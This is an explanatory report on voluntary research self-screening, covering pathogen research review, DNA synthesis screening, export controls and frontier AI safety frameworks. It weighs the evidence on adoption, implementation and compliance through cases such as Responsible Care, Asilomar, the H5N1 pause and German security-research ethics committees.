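# Voluntary research screening: who adopts it and what predicts compliance

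## What research self-screening is and how uptake is measured

In research self-screening, an institution checks its own research, orders, exports or products for dangerous uses. A self-screening regime sets out who does the checking, what they check, which criteria they use, and what happens when they find something of concern. Universities screen pathogen experiments and technology with military uses, companies that make synthetic DNA screen incoming orders, and developers of artificial intelligence screen new models.

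Governments and funders rely on self-screening because the people inside a laboratory know more about its work than a visiting inspector could. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a US health department page on earlier rules for biology, says institutions are given oversight because they are the most familiar with their own research. Institutions also have the most to gain from that research going ahead, and much of the argument about self-screening is over whether their familiarity matters more than their interest in the outcome.

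Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a virologist at an American university who wants to know whether a bird virus could adapt to mammals must screen her own project before applying for federal money. She decides whether the work could lead to any of seven outcomes, such as a change in the range of hosts a virus can infect, and attests to her answer in writing. If it could, she and her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with life-science expertise and no conflict of interest, write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, they add a fuller assessment and a plan for limiting the risk, and a single federal review body then makes a recommendation. Work that meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research (roughly, research that makes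 a biological agent more dangerous) can't get federal money. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a July notice telling National Institutes of Health grantees about the policy, left already flagged projects on pause until the agency had written its own requirements.

A customer orders DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out what a supplier must do to qualify under the White House policy of 5 November 2026. The supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through screening software verified by NIST, the federal standards institute. It must also check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least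 eight years.

In the third case, a doctoral student from abroad joins an engineering group that works with export-controlled technology. Nothing is shipped, but US law treats releasing that technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". The university therefore has to work out whether the technology is on a control list, which country's rules apply to the student, and whether releasing the technology to that student requires a licence. If it does, the university applies for one or keeps the student away from the relevant equipment and files.

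Finally, an AI developer wants to release a new model. Many leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for how they will test their most capable models and what they will do if the tests go badly. Staff check whether the model could, for example, give real help to someone building a biological weapon. They compare the result with a threshold the company chose beforehand, then release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Unlike the virologist, who is held to criteria somebody else wrote, the company writes the rules, runs the tests and earns the money from the release.

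### How binding a regime is

People sometimes call these arrangements "voluntary mandates". The two words are compatible because a mandate is an instruction addressed to everyone of a certain kind, and whether it is voluntary depends on what happens to those who ignore it. For example, the U.S. government "strongly" encourages laboratories that take no federal money to set up equivalent oversight. It doesn't oblige them to, but it says that failure to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funding later on.

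Compulsion comes in degrees, and it helps to sort them by what an institution stands to lose.

| Degree of compulsion | How it works | What an institution risks by ignoring it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A government or professional body publishes guidance | Nothing direct | Federal encouragement to privately funded laboratories |
| Public pledge | The institution announces what it will do | Embarrassment, lost trust | Frontier safety frameworks, where no law stands behind them |
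| Condition of membership | An association admits only those who sign up | Expulsion | The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme |
| Funding condition | A funder attaches the rule to its grants and contracts | Present and future money | Federal review of risky pathogen research |
| Legal duty with inspection and penalties | A law binds everyone who does the activity | Fines, a lost licence, prosecution | Export controls |

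A programme's formal status is a poor guide to how strongly it binds its members. Responsible Care, which US chemical manufacturers set up after the Bhopal disaster and a long decline in public opinion, was formally a condition of membership in their trade association. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the programme's first years, King and Lenox report that the association had never expelled a company for falling short. Firms assessed their own progress once a year, the chief executive signed the form, and one member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In practice, the requirement was close to a pledge. A pledge can also influence firms more than its wording suggests if a regulator is visibly ready to act should it fail. King later made a similar argument in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry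 Self-Regulation?*, writing that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

Funding conditions are partly voluntary and partly mandatory. A university can decline a federal grant but must follow the rules if it accepts one, and a research university that declined all federal money would be a very different institution. Under the 2026 pathogen policy, an institution that violates its oversight and reporting obligations may immediately lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

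The same screening rules can be mandatory for one institution and voluntary for another. The new DNA policy requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy from approved suppliers. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a bulletin of regulatory changes, lists the NIH deadlines as 13 July 2027 for synthetic DNA and RNA and 11 October 2027 for the benchtop machines that print them. A privately funded laboratory can buy from any supplier. NTI points out that suppliers with both kinds of customer may choose to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Economists would call them free riders, because they benefit from the safety and good reputation that other firms' screening provides.

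Whether a requirement applies can also depend on an institution's size. NIH announced in 2025 that institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support would have to certify that they run a research security programme that includes export control training. A small college below the threshold is exempt from that requirement but must still follow export control law. A requirement can also cover only part of a campus's research or all of it. Under the pathogen policy, a university with federal life-science money must evaluate all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, while a biotech start-up doing the same experiments with venture capital does not have to evaluate any.

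How voluntary a screening regime is can also change over time. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces DNA screening back to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and to software that private companies developed in the mid-2000s for voluntary use. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes more recent executive orders, bills in Congress, and calls from part of the industry for binding rules. A statement such as "DNA screening is voluntary" can therefore be checked only if it specifies a date and a customer.

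### Adoption, implementation, coverage and effect

When someone reports that most institutions "comply" with a regime, they could mean any of four things.

Adoption is the formal step of signing a pledge, writing a policy or naming a committee. Implementation is carrying out the checks, which involves assigning staff, keeping records and making decisions. Coverage is the share of all relevant research, orders or models that anyone screens. Effect on risk is whether screening makes the world safer. It is by far the hardest of the four to observe, because the accidents and attacks that screening is meant to prevent are rare even without it.

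Widespread screening can still miss dangerous orders. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set separate 2030 targets for uptake and accuracy on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers. They also want 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, where testers pose as customers with something to hide. A company that screens every order and customer could count towards the first target but fail these tests because its software misses dangerous sequences. The first target, which they call coverage, also measures the share of companies that screen, not the share of orders screened. If the companies that don't screen are large, or are the ones a malicious buyer would seek out, coverage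 would overstate the protection that screening provides.

Coverage matters in particular because the benefits of screening may rise faster than coverage does. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which Sentinel Bio commissioned, modelled three policies over ten years. The estimated annual benefits were €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for a condition on EU funding, and €4.6 billion for an EU-wide law. In the model, benefits rise faster than coverage because each additional supplier that screens removes one of the places an evader could turn to. The euro figures are only as reliable as the assumptions about very rare disasters, and they aren't based on observed changes in suppliers' behaviour. The mechanism is plausible without them, though, because evaders can turn to any supplier that doesn't screen.

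Sociologists have long studied the gap between adoption and implementation. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, observed that an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and procedures) often has little to do with its daily work. They argued that society comes to expect certain structures of any respectable organisation, so having them brings legitimacy and money whether or not they do any good. But general rules fit particular work poorly, so enforcing them strictly would be costly, and inspecting the results would expose the misfit. The organisation therefore keeps the structure but loosens its connection to the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It delegates to professionals, keeps its goals vague and avoids inspection. One of their examples is a No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owner against a charge of negligence even if everyone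 ignores it.

Symbolic adoption means adopting a programme with little or no implementation. King and Lenox use this term, which is more common than "ceremonially", the word Meyer and Rowan, whom they cite, used for how organisations adopt such programmes. Symbolic adoption need not involve lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that people inside decoupled organisations mostly act in good faith and work hard to make things run. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and governments often take the paperwork at face value because looking closer would be awkward for everyone.

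The 1977 paper presents a theory with illustrations and offers hypotheses for others to test, so it can't be used to estimate how many biosafety committees exist in name only. It does predict that decoupling should be worst where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Research screening fits that description closely, because a review committee's output is the absence of a catastrophe.

Measured uptake depends heavily on what one counts, as an invented example shows. In a country with 100 research universities and 400 risky biology projects, the government asks every university to review such projects, and 90 write a policy saying that they will. Of those 90, 45 have a committee that has met and decided at least one case in the past year. Those 45 universities host 200 of the 400 projects, but their committees see only the projects that researchers bring to them. Researchers recognise and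 report three in ten, so the committees see 60 projects.

| What one counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Universities with a written policy | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Universities with a working committee | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Risky projects reviewed | 60 of 400 | 15% |

A minister could truthfully report 90% compliance, a critic 15%, and the committees 100%, since they reviewed every project that reached them. If the committees asked for changes to six of the 60 projects they reviewed, screening altered 1.5% of the country's risky research, whether or not the changes were improvements.

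The scores don't have to fall in that order. Suppose that only the ten largest universities had working committees, that these ten hosted 240 of the projects, and that their researchers reported every one. Coverage would then be 60%, even though only 10% of institutions were implementing the regime. An idle committee also isn't always symbolic, since some of the 55 universities without a working committee may have had nothing to review.

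### Why the numbers are hard to trust

In the invented country, the number of risky projects was given. In real life nobody knows it, and it depends on how risky research is defined. The US rules of 2012 and 2014 covered dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. They applied to 15 named agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, so a clerk could count most of the risky projects by checking against a list. But ASPR acknowledged that research outside the list might be just as worrying, and left institutions to decide whether to look at it.

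The 2026 policy replaces the list with a judgement about risk. It covers research on any biological agent if the work could lead to one of the seven outcomes and the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". This covers more of the research that matters but makes that research harder to count, since two competent virologists can disagree about the same proposal. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that some scientists, including supporters of tighter regulation, worry that the vague wording will complicate the rules.

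Tests and random audits can supply a missing denominator. A tester who sends suppliers 50 disguised orders for dangerous sequences knows that they should catch all 50. NIST is to run such tests on DNA screeners and suppliers. For pathogen research, the federal review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the attestations in which researchers declared their work free of concern. If it audited a random 1,000 of 4,000 attestations and found five wrong, it could estimate that about 20 were wrong in all, which would be the first estimate of what self-screening misses. But because the policy uses the words "may" and "up to", the body could do no audits in a year and still comply.

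Most of the available figures come from the institutions themselves. They may be accurate, but the institutions have the most to lose from reporting poor results. Individual researchers also have an incentive to understate risk. A virologist who says that her project might be dangerous faces a committee, a risk assessment and possibly a federal review of about 90 days. If she says that it isn't dangerous, she risks a penalty only if somebody checks. When the number of flagged projects drops after a rule tightens, it is therefore impossible to tell from the reports alone whether scientists have stopped doing risky work or stopped calling it risky.

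If the institutions that volunteer for self-screening already differ from those that don't, a comparison between the two groups reflects those differences as well as the effect of self-screening. This selection bias would favour self-screening if the most conscientious institutions joined first, but a study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, found the opposite pattern. King and Lenox followed about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that US law requires factories to report and weighting each chemical by how poisonous it is. Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, and so were firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that such firms had the most to gain from the cover that membership gave them.

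Members of the programme improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly, so the fall of nearly half in emissions across the whole industry over the period isn't by itself evidence that the programme worked. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the study is better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

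The researchers could do this work only because a legal register of emissions covered both members and non-members, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Research screening has no such register, so the next best option is to compare the same institutions before and after a rule changes, or to compare institutions just inside a rule's reach with similar ones just outside it.

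Because the evidence is patchy, informed people hold three different views. One is that self-governance works, because scientists and companies know their own research best and have reputations to protect. Another is that most institutions would comply if they had the means, and that gaps in compliance come from a lack of staff, expertise and clear definitions. The third is that screening will stay partial and often symbolic until someone outside the institution can inspect it and impose meaningful penalties for failure.

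## The case for leaving screening to scientists and companies

Supporters of self-governance argue that practitioners know the risks best, can change their rules faster than a legislature can, and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. These arguments don't assume that scientists are unusually virtuous. Many supporters add that outside compulsion can weaken the sense of duty that careful work depends on.

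Genetic engineering offers an example of what insiders know. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. No rule covered the experiment, and few officials would have known enough to ask about it. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard of the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

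Companies also know things about their services and customers, most of which an inspector with a list of dangerous agents would miss. For *Synthetic Biology Industry Practices and Opportunities for Biosecurity and Potential Roles* (2019), Carter and DiEuliis spoke to 37 people from the industry that makes tools for engineering living things. Many of the industry's most powerful services are tuned to common laboratory microbes such as *E. coli* and yeast, so they might be of limited use to someone working on a pathogen. The firms that sell these services usually have few customers and work closely with each one, which would make it hard for a malicious customer to avoid attention.

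People who know the risks don't always act on them, though. Most of the people Carter and DiEuliis spoke to thought misuse was worth guarding against, but a few objected to singling out synthetic biology for scrutiny, and some saw spreading the tools as widely as possible as a goal in itself. Many, but not all, of the companies selling the more accessible products screened their customers in some way. The interviewees were also willing to discuss biosecurity for a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so they were probably more concerned about it than their competitors were.

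One argument is that laws keep up poorly with research. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, hold that legislation can control the risks only to a limited extent, because methods keep changing and nobody can reliably predict how results will be used. A professional body can revise a guideline at its next meeting, and companies can act before a law requires it, as the DNA suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium did when they agreed on a screening protocol in 2009.

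Rules that practitioners write are also more likely to fit the work, and a scientist who breaks them lets down colleagues rather than a distant ministry. If these advantages matter as much as supporters think, scientists should follow such rules even when nobody enforces them. Biologists have tested this twice by agreeing to stop some research.

### Two pauses that scientists called themselves

By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson and two of the technique's inventors, published a letter in *Science*. They asked laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they didn't naturally have, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. They had no authority over anyone, but by the organisers'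 own later accounts, laboratories complied. The pause held for about seven months, until some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

The participants replaced the pause with graded precautions. Most experiments could go ahead if the laboratory's containment matched the estimated risk, in some cases using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few of the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines along these lines that its grantees had to follow, and it relaxed them over the next few years as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great. The scientists acted much faster than Congress, which debated several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none of them.

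The 1974 pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, many of the people running them knew one another, and all of them had to wait the same few months. Compliance became less reliable once laboratories were competing for a result. In 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH hadn't yet certified. The public learned of it months later from a journalist at *Science*.

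Asilomar's organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting is better evidence of how scientists handle accidents than of how they handle deliberate misuse. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

The second pause lasted longer than the first but resolved fewer questions. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for people. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days.

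The 60-day pause lasted a year. As far as is known, the signatories kept to it until 23 January 2013, when 40 researchers announced that the work could resume. They argued that the pause had served its purpose by giving governments time to review their policies and scientists time to explain the benefits. Laboratories in the United States, and those elsewhere with US funding, were to wait until the US government had settled its rules for funding the research.

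But the disputed experiments were already finished when the pause began, and both papers appeared while it was in force. The signatories also decided among themselves when the conditions for resuming had been met. Critics who thought that nobody should do the experiments had no say in that decision. The disagreement returned in October 2014, when the US government halted new funding for work of this kind.

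Both episodes support the view that scientists can act quickly and will keep a public promise, at least in a small field and for a year or so. Permanent screening is harder, because thousands of people who made no such promise have to carry out routine checks on projects that get no press coverage.

### Germany's ethics committees

Germany has tried to build a permanent regime with very little compulsion. After the H5N1 dispute, Germans argued at length over whether to legislate. Britta Siegmund, a vice-president of the DFG, recalls in Dreyer's interview *Militärforschung* (2026) that scientists said self-regulation would be best. The German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, recommended a law in 2014. That year the DFG and the Leopoldina published recommendations instead, and they set up a joint committee, which Siegmund now co-chairs, to promote them.

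They asked research institutions to create committees for ethics in security-relevant research, known by the German initials KEF. Under the joint committee's model statutes, researchers should consult their KEF before starting a project that carries significant security-relevant risks, for example because someone else could directly misuse the results. The KEF weighs the risks against the benefits and gives an advisory opinion, usually within a week to three months. The researcher remains responsible for the decision.

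The advice comes with some outside pressure, which Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024) describe in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, the joint committee's fifth report. The DFG asks applicants who see a direct risk of serious misuse to explain how the benefits compare and how they could reduce the danger. In some of its funding calls, the federal research ministry requires applicants to involve their institution's KEF if there is one. Four states' higher education laws explicitly require the involvement of research ethics committees. Germany therefore doesn't show what scientists would do without outside pressure.

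Adoption has been wide in Germany, which by September 2024 had at least 122 KEFs or comparable bodies advising more than 300 institutions. About 100 institutions had their own body and 240 shared one. Some relied on a single commissioner, and universities of applied sciences had hardly any committees or commissioners. Growth had levelled off over the previous two years. The DFG has since announced a newer report, in *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026), so these totals may have changed.

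Researchers have used the committees much less than these numbers suggest. Across four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert count at least 124 cases, or about 15 a year for the whole country. The KEFs advised outright against nine of them.

The most recent survey, covering 2022 and 2023, went to 142 people whom institutions had named as contacts for security-relevant research, and 72 replied. Their institutions had 59 KEFs, 11 of which had advised on at least 30 projects between them. If those replies were complete, about four in five of the KEFs handled no projects in those two years. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert assume that the true number of cases is significantly higher, since half the contacts didn't answer. Even if the other half had reported as many projects, the total would be around 60 in two years.

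The committees can be demanding when a case reaches them. They have required researchers to show the KEF risky results from work on potentially pandemic pathogens before publishing them, and in some cases have advised against creating pathogen variants that nobody had described before. They also recommended a higher biosafety level than the state authority had specified. Here the scientists were stricter than the regulator, which is the best evidence in the German material for the claim that practitioners know the risks best.

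The two projects that KEFs rejected outright in 2022 and 2023 raised concerns about military ties. One KEF judged an energy research project to be a clear case of arms cooperation. The other project had Chinese partners who were known to work with the Chinese military. Germany created the committees largely because of worries about dangerous knowledge, but they now spend part of their time considering who the research partners are. Sixteen of them had also discussed export controls.

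The number of cases may be low because seriously worrying research is a rare exception in universities, as Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert think. It may also be low because the definition covers only work that a third party could misuse directly to cause significant harm. Siegmund says in *Militärforschung* that little is left under such a strict definition.

The other explanation is that researchers aren't coming forward. Contacts rated their KEF's visibility within their institution below 50 out of 100 on average, and a quarter rated it below 30. Only 14 of the 72 knew of any teaching at their institution that covered the subject. Siegmund also believes many lead researchers don't realise the responsibility is theirs. Practitioners may well know the risks best, but that is of little use if they don't know they are supposed to look for them.

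The surveys count only projects that reached a committee, so they can't show which interpretation is right. Only a random audit of the projects that never reached one could determine that.

### What journals catch

If laboratories let risky research through, journal editors can still decline to publish it. In February 2003, little more than a year after the anthrax letters in the United States, a group of editors and scientists published a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals. They accepted that the potential harm of publishing a paper would sometimes outweigh the benefit, and that editors should then require changes or reject the paper.

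Few journals turned this into a policy. Resnik, Barner and Dinse (2011), in *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals*, contacted the editors of 400 randomly chosen journals, and about four in ten replied. Of the journals that replied, roughly 8% had a written policy on dual-use research, and roughly 6% had reviewed any such research in the previous five years. These figures are less damning than they look, because a dentistry journal, for example, has little need for a policy on pathogens. The important question is whether the journals that receive risky papers check them.

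The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes much of that work, did check its submissions. By its own count, it received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002, gave special screening to about 300 that dealt with agents on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and sent two of those to its full publications board. As in Germany, very few cases were difficult, and the count depended on what the screeners recognised as difficult.

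Journal editors also see a manuscript only after the experiment is over, when the authors may already have told other people about it. Fouchier had described his ferret results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, months before the argument over publication became public. The US advisory board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the authors had revised their papers. If one editor firmly refuses a paper, the author can still try another journal or post it online.

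### Would penalties weaken the sense of duty?

Neither a KEF nor a journal editor can fine anyone, and some defenders of self-governance see that as a strength. They worry that outside incentives such as fines would displace researchers' own reasons for doing the right thing, an effect economists call crowding out. A researcher might begin to check only whether the rules list an experiment, and stop considering whether it could hurt someone.

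The best-known evidence comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, counted the parents who collected their children late over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about three dollars, for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late collections at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks and stayed at the higher level after those centres dropped the fine in week 17.

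Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made her time something they could buy. Or they may not have known how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. If the second explanation is right, the parents did not lose a sense of duty, and the result would only be a warning against setting penalties too low.

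The size of the incentive seems to matter. In a companion paper, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same two economists gave students a test and paid some of them for each correct answer. Students paid a tiny amount did worse than unpaid students, while those paid more did better than both. If penalties work similarly, a token fine could be worse than none, but a large one could still improve behaviour.

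The day-care result may not transfer to research institutions. Under the 2026 US pathogen policy, a university could lose its federal life-science funding, and no university would treat that loss as a fee for convenience. A late parent has to face the teacher who stayed behind, whereas a virologist who fails to flag an experiment usually faces nobody, so there may be less guilt and informal pressure for a penalty to displace. A university's compliance also depends on staff and budgets as well as individual conscience, and a penalty can give compliance staff an argument for more money.

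Individual scientists are more like the parents in the experiment. German researchers consult a KEF partly for their own protection, according to Siegmund, and they might be slower to share a doubt with a committee that had to report them to a regulator. That would be a real drawback of compulsion, but it comes from fear of punishment, and lawmakers could reduce it by protecting people who ask for advice in good faith. Removing the fine in the experiment didn't bring back the old behaviour, which is a warning for governments that tighten and loosen their rules every few years.

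Companies don't develop a sense of duty just because they face no penalties. The chemical firms in Responsible Care faced none in its early years, and they reduced their pollution no faster than non-members.

### The EU's nanotechnology code

In 2008 the European Commission published a code of conduct for research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. The code covered safety, ethics, sustainability, transparency and accountability. The Commission invited member states to endorse these principles, build them into national research policy and report voluntarily on what they had done.

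RAND Europe reviewed the code as a precedent for voluntary DNA screening and found broad political support but uneven adoption. This is a hard case for supporters of self-governance because hardly anyone opposed the code. Many governments mentioned its principles in strategy documents, but none turned the code itself into binding law. RAND Europe concludes that it mainly set an agenda and gave people a shared vocabulary.

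Defenders can fairly answer that a voluntary code hasn't failed just because nobody made it compulsory. It was meant to change how people thought about responsible research, and institutions can take up its ideas without adopting the code itself. RAND Europe gives the example of France, which addressed the ethics of nanotechnology through its national ethics committee, adopted a national charter for researchers in 2015, and required companies to declare the nanoparticles they produce or import.

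The French example is weaker evidence of the code's influence than it appears. The ethics committee's opinion dates from 2007, a year before the code, so the code can't have inspired it. RAND Europe itself attributes the development of French policy mainly to domestic debates about risk, health and the environment. Showing that the code made a difference would require evidence that laboratories or ministries changed what they did because of it, not just a list of similar ideas in later documents.

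The nanoparticle register is the most concrete of the French measures and the least voluntary, because the environmental code requires companies to declare their nanoparticles. Even so, when the national health and safety agency reviewed the register in 2020, it recommended better data, wider reporting and improved traceability.

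## The case that institutions lack the means to comply

People who run compliance offices tend to blame weak screening on a lack of means. They say a few overworked staff can't apply vague and overlapping rules to hundreds of projects. If they are right, government penalties without more staff or guidance will mostly produce more paperwork rather than better screening.

In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers met for two days in Reno, Nevada, to discuss a new US policy on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that most of them supported the policy's aims, but many didn't know how to apply it. The policy covered experiments that change which hosts a pathogen can infect, and one participant said that people at their university did this all the time with organisms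 of moderate risk. Another asked whether a "risk mitigation plan" meant stopping the research, switching to a different organism, or limiting who could read the results. A third had asked a White House office for the extra guidance it had promised on DNA screening. The office replied that it wouldn't issue any, and asked to hear what universities ended up doing.

President Trump rescinded the policy in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect, so universities had prepared for rules they never had to follow. Its 2026 replacement also relies on reviewers' judgement, so it won't end the arguments over definitions.

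The rules also overlap. Parker (2024), a biosecurity specialist, told a Senate committee that the United States had several overlapping policies for research on hazardous pathogens. Gillum and Vogel write in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) that several bodies may review the same experiment and reach conflicting decisions, without clear evidence that the overlap improves safety. Universities have similar complaints about other kinds of screening, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the export control guidance they receive.

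### A survey of biosafety staff

Most of the numbers behind this view come from a survey by Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*. In March and April 2024 they wrote to 1,096 people who were either members of the main professional association for biosafety or listed with NIH as contacts for their institution's biosafety committee. About half (541) answered at least some of the questions. Excluding 21 who worked abroad left 520 respondents at universities, government laboratories, companies and other workplaces.

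The sample leaves out institutions that have no biosafety committee and no members in the association, and these institutions probably have the least capacity. The questions were also optional, and many respondents skipped some of them.

Of the 392 survey respondents who gave the size of their institution's biosafety and biosecurity team, 43% reported fewer than three practitioners and 35% reported five or more. These percentages count respondents rather than institutions, and larger teams could send in more replies, so the share of institutions with fewer than three practitioners is probably higher than 43%.

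| Practitioners at the institution | Respondents | Institution does dual-use research of concern | Institution reviews experiments the policy doesn't cover | Average rating of channels for reporting non-compliance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 14% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 81 | 17% | 45% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 45 | 21% | 49% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 42 | 43% | 66% | 3.8 |
| 5 or more | 137 | 56% | 56% | 4.0 |

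The percentages cover only those who answered each question with a yes or no.

People in larger biosafety teams were much more likely to say that their institution did dual-use research of concern. The simplest explanation is that institutions hire staff because they have risky research to oversee. But scientists might take on such work only where there are staff to support it, or a large team might recognise dual-use research that a lone officer would miss. Only the last explanation would mean that understaffed institutions are overlooking risky projects, and the survey can't distinguish it from the others.

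Gillum and colleagues lean towards capacity as the explanation. They suggest that larger groups are better equipped for high-risk research, and that the best team size is four. The survey can't support that number, because at most 42 respondents worked in teams of four. Those teams reviewed experiments outside the policy more often than larger teams did, but with so few people, the ten-percentage-point gap could easily be due to chance.

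A better test would compare institutions with similar research and different staffing, or follow the same institutions as they hire. The public data for *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* would allow a rough version, checking whether respondents in larger teams more often have a review committee and train their researchers, among those whose workplaces handle the most tightly regulated pathogens. But the data don't identify institutions, so nobody could tell which respondents work at the same one.

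Staff in large teams thought their reporting channels, such as anonymous hotlines and online forms, worked better, and government respondents rated theirs higher (4.1) than commercial respondents did (3.4). These ratings are limited as evidence because some respondents presumably run the channels they rated, and the survey didn't count the problems reported through them.

Dual-use research was most common at government institutions, where 52% of respondents reported it, and least common at commercial ones, at 17%. Respondents' ratings of financial support for oversight, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), are more relevant to capacity. Those at universities rated support for the select agent programme, which regulates listed pathogens and toxins by law, at 2.9. They gave 2.1 to support for oversight of dual-use research and 1.8 to support for oversight of enhanced pandemic pathogens, both of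 which were imposed through funding conditions.

Compliance offices can fairly say that the two lower scores show a shortage of money. But universities seem to have found more money for the programme with legal force, which suggests that capacity depends partly on compulsion. University respondents also rated the difficulty of administering the dual-use policy at 3.0, halfway between extremely easy and extremely difficult. That rating does not suggest that the policy overwhelmed their offices, although they were rating the older policy, which had a fixed list.

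Sixty-four respondents, from at least 49 institutions, said that their workplace did research that could create enhanced pandemic pathogens, but only three institutions had submitted such research to the federal health department for review. Gillum and colleagues offer three possible reasons: respondents may have read the definition more broadly than the department did, most of the work may have had no federal funding, or the department may have missed most of it. More staff would do little about the work without federal funding, since the policy didn't apply to it.

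### The "implementation gap"

In October 2025 the biosafety practitioners Gillum and Moritz extended the argument to DNA screening in *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*. They describe an "implementation gap" between what policies demand and what institutions can do. They write that university biosafety offices commonly have fewer than three full-time professionals, who must also handle chemical safety, animal research, training and accidents. They cite the 2024 survey, but it covered many kinds of workplace and counted practitioners rather than full-time posts. Small offices are common, but the survey doesn't show that they are the norm at universities.

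Many review committees also lack the range of expertise to judge biosecurity risks, according to Gillum and Moritz. Purchasing is another weak point because many scientists can buy DNA with an institutional credit card, usually without advance approval. Tight budgets push them towards the cheapest supplier, whether or not it screens. A federally funded scientist with such a card could break the November 2026 rule on approved suppliers before the compliance office knew about the order. Screening new orders also does not cover the tens of thousands of older DNA constructs that a laboratory may have in its freezers, often with little documentation.

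Gillum and Moritz think that unclear rules lead some people to flag harmless material to protect themselves, which uses up reviewers' time, and lead others to avoid material or conversations that might trigger a review. An office could then process a growing number of cases while fewer of the important ones reach it.

All this is plausible, but Gillum and Moritz drew on their own experience and earlier literature rather than new measurements. They don't estimate how many orders bypass approval or how often reviewers flag harmless material. Both declared that they had worked for a consulting firm, and one of their main recommendations is more federal money for biosafety. Gillum is also the first author of the survey, the workshop study and the 2026 white paper, so agreement among these four sources is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be.

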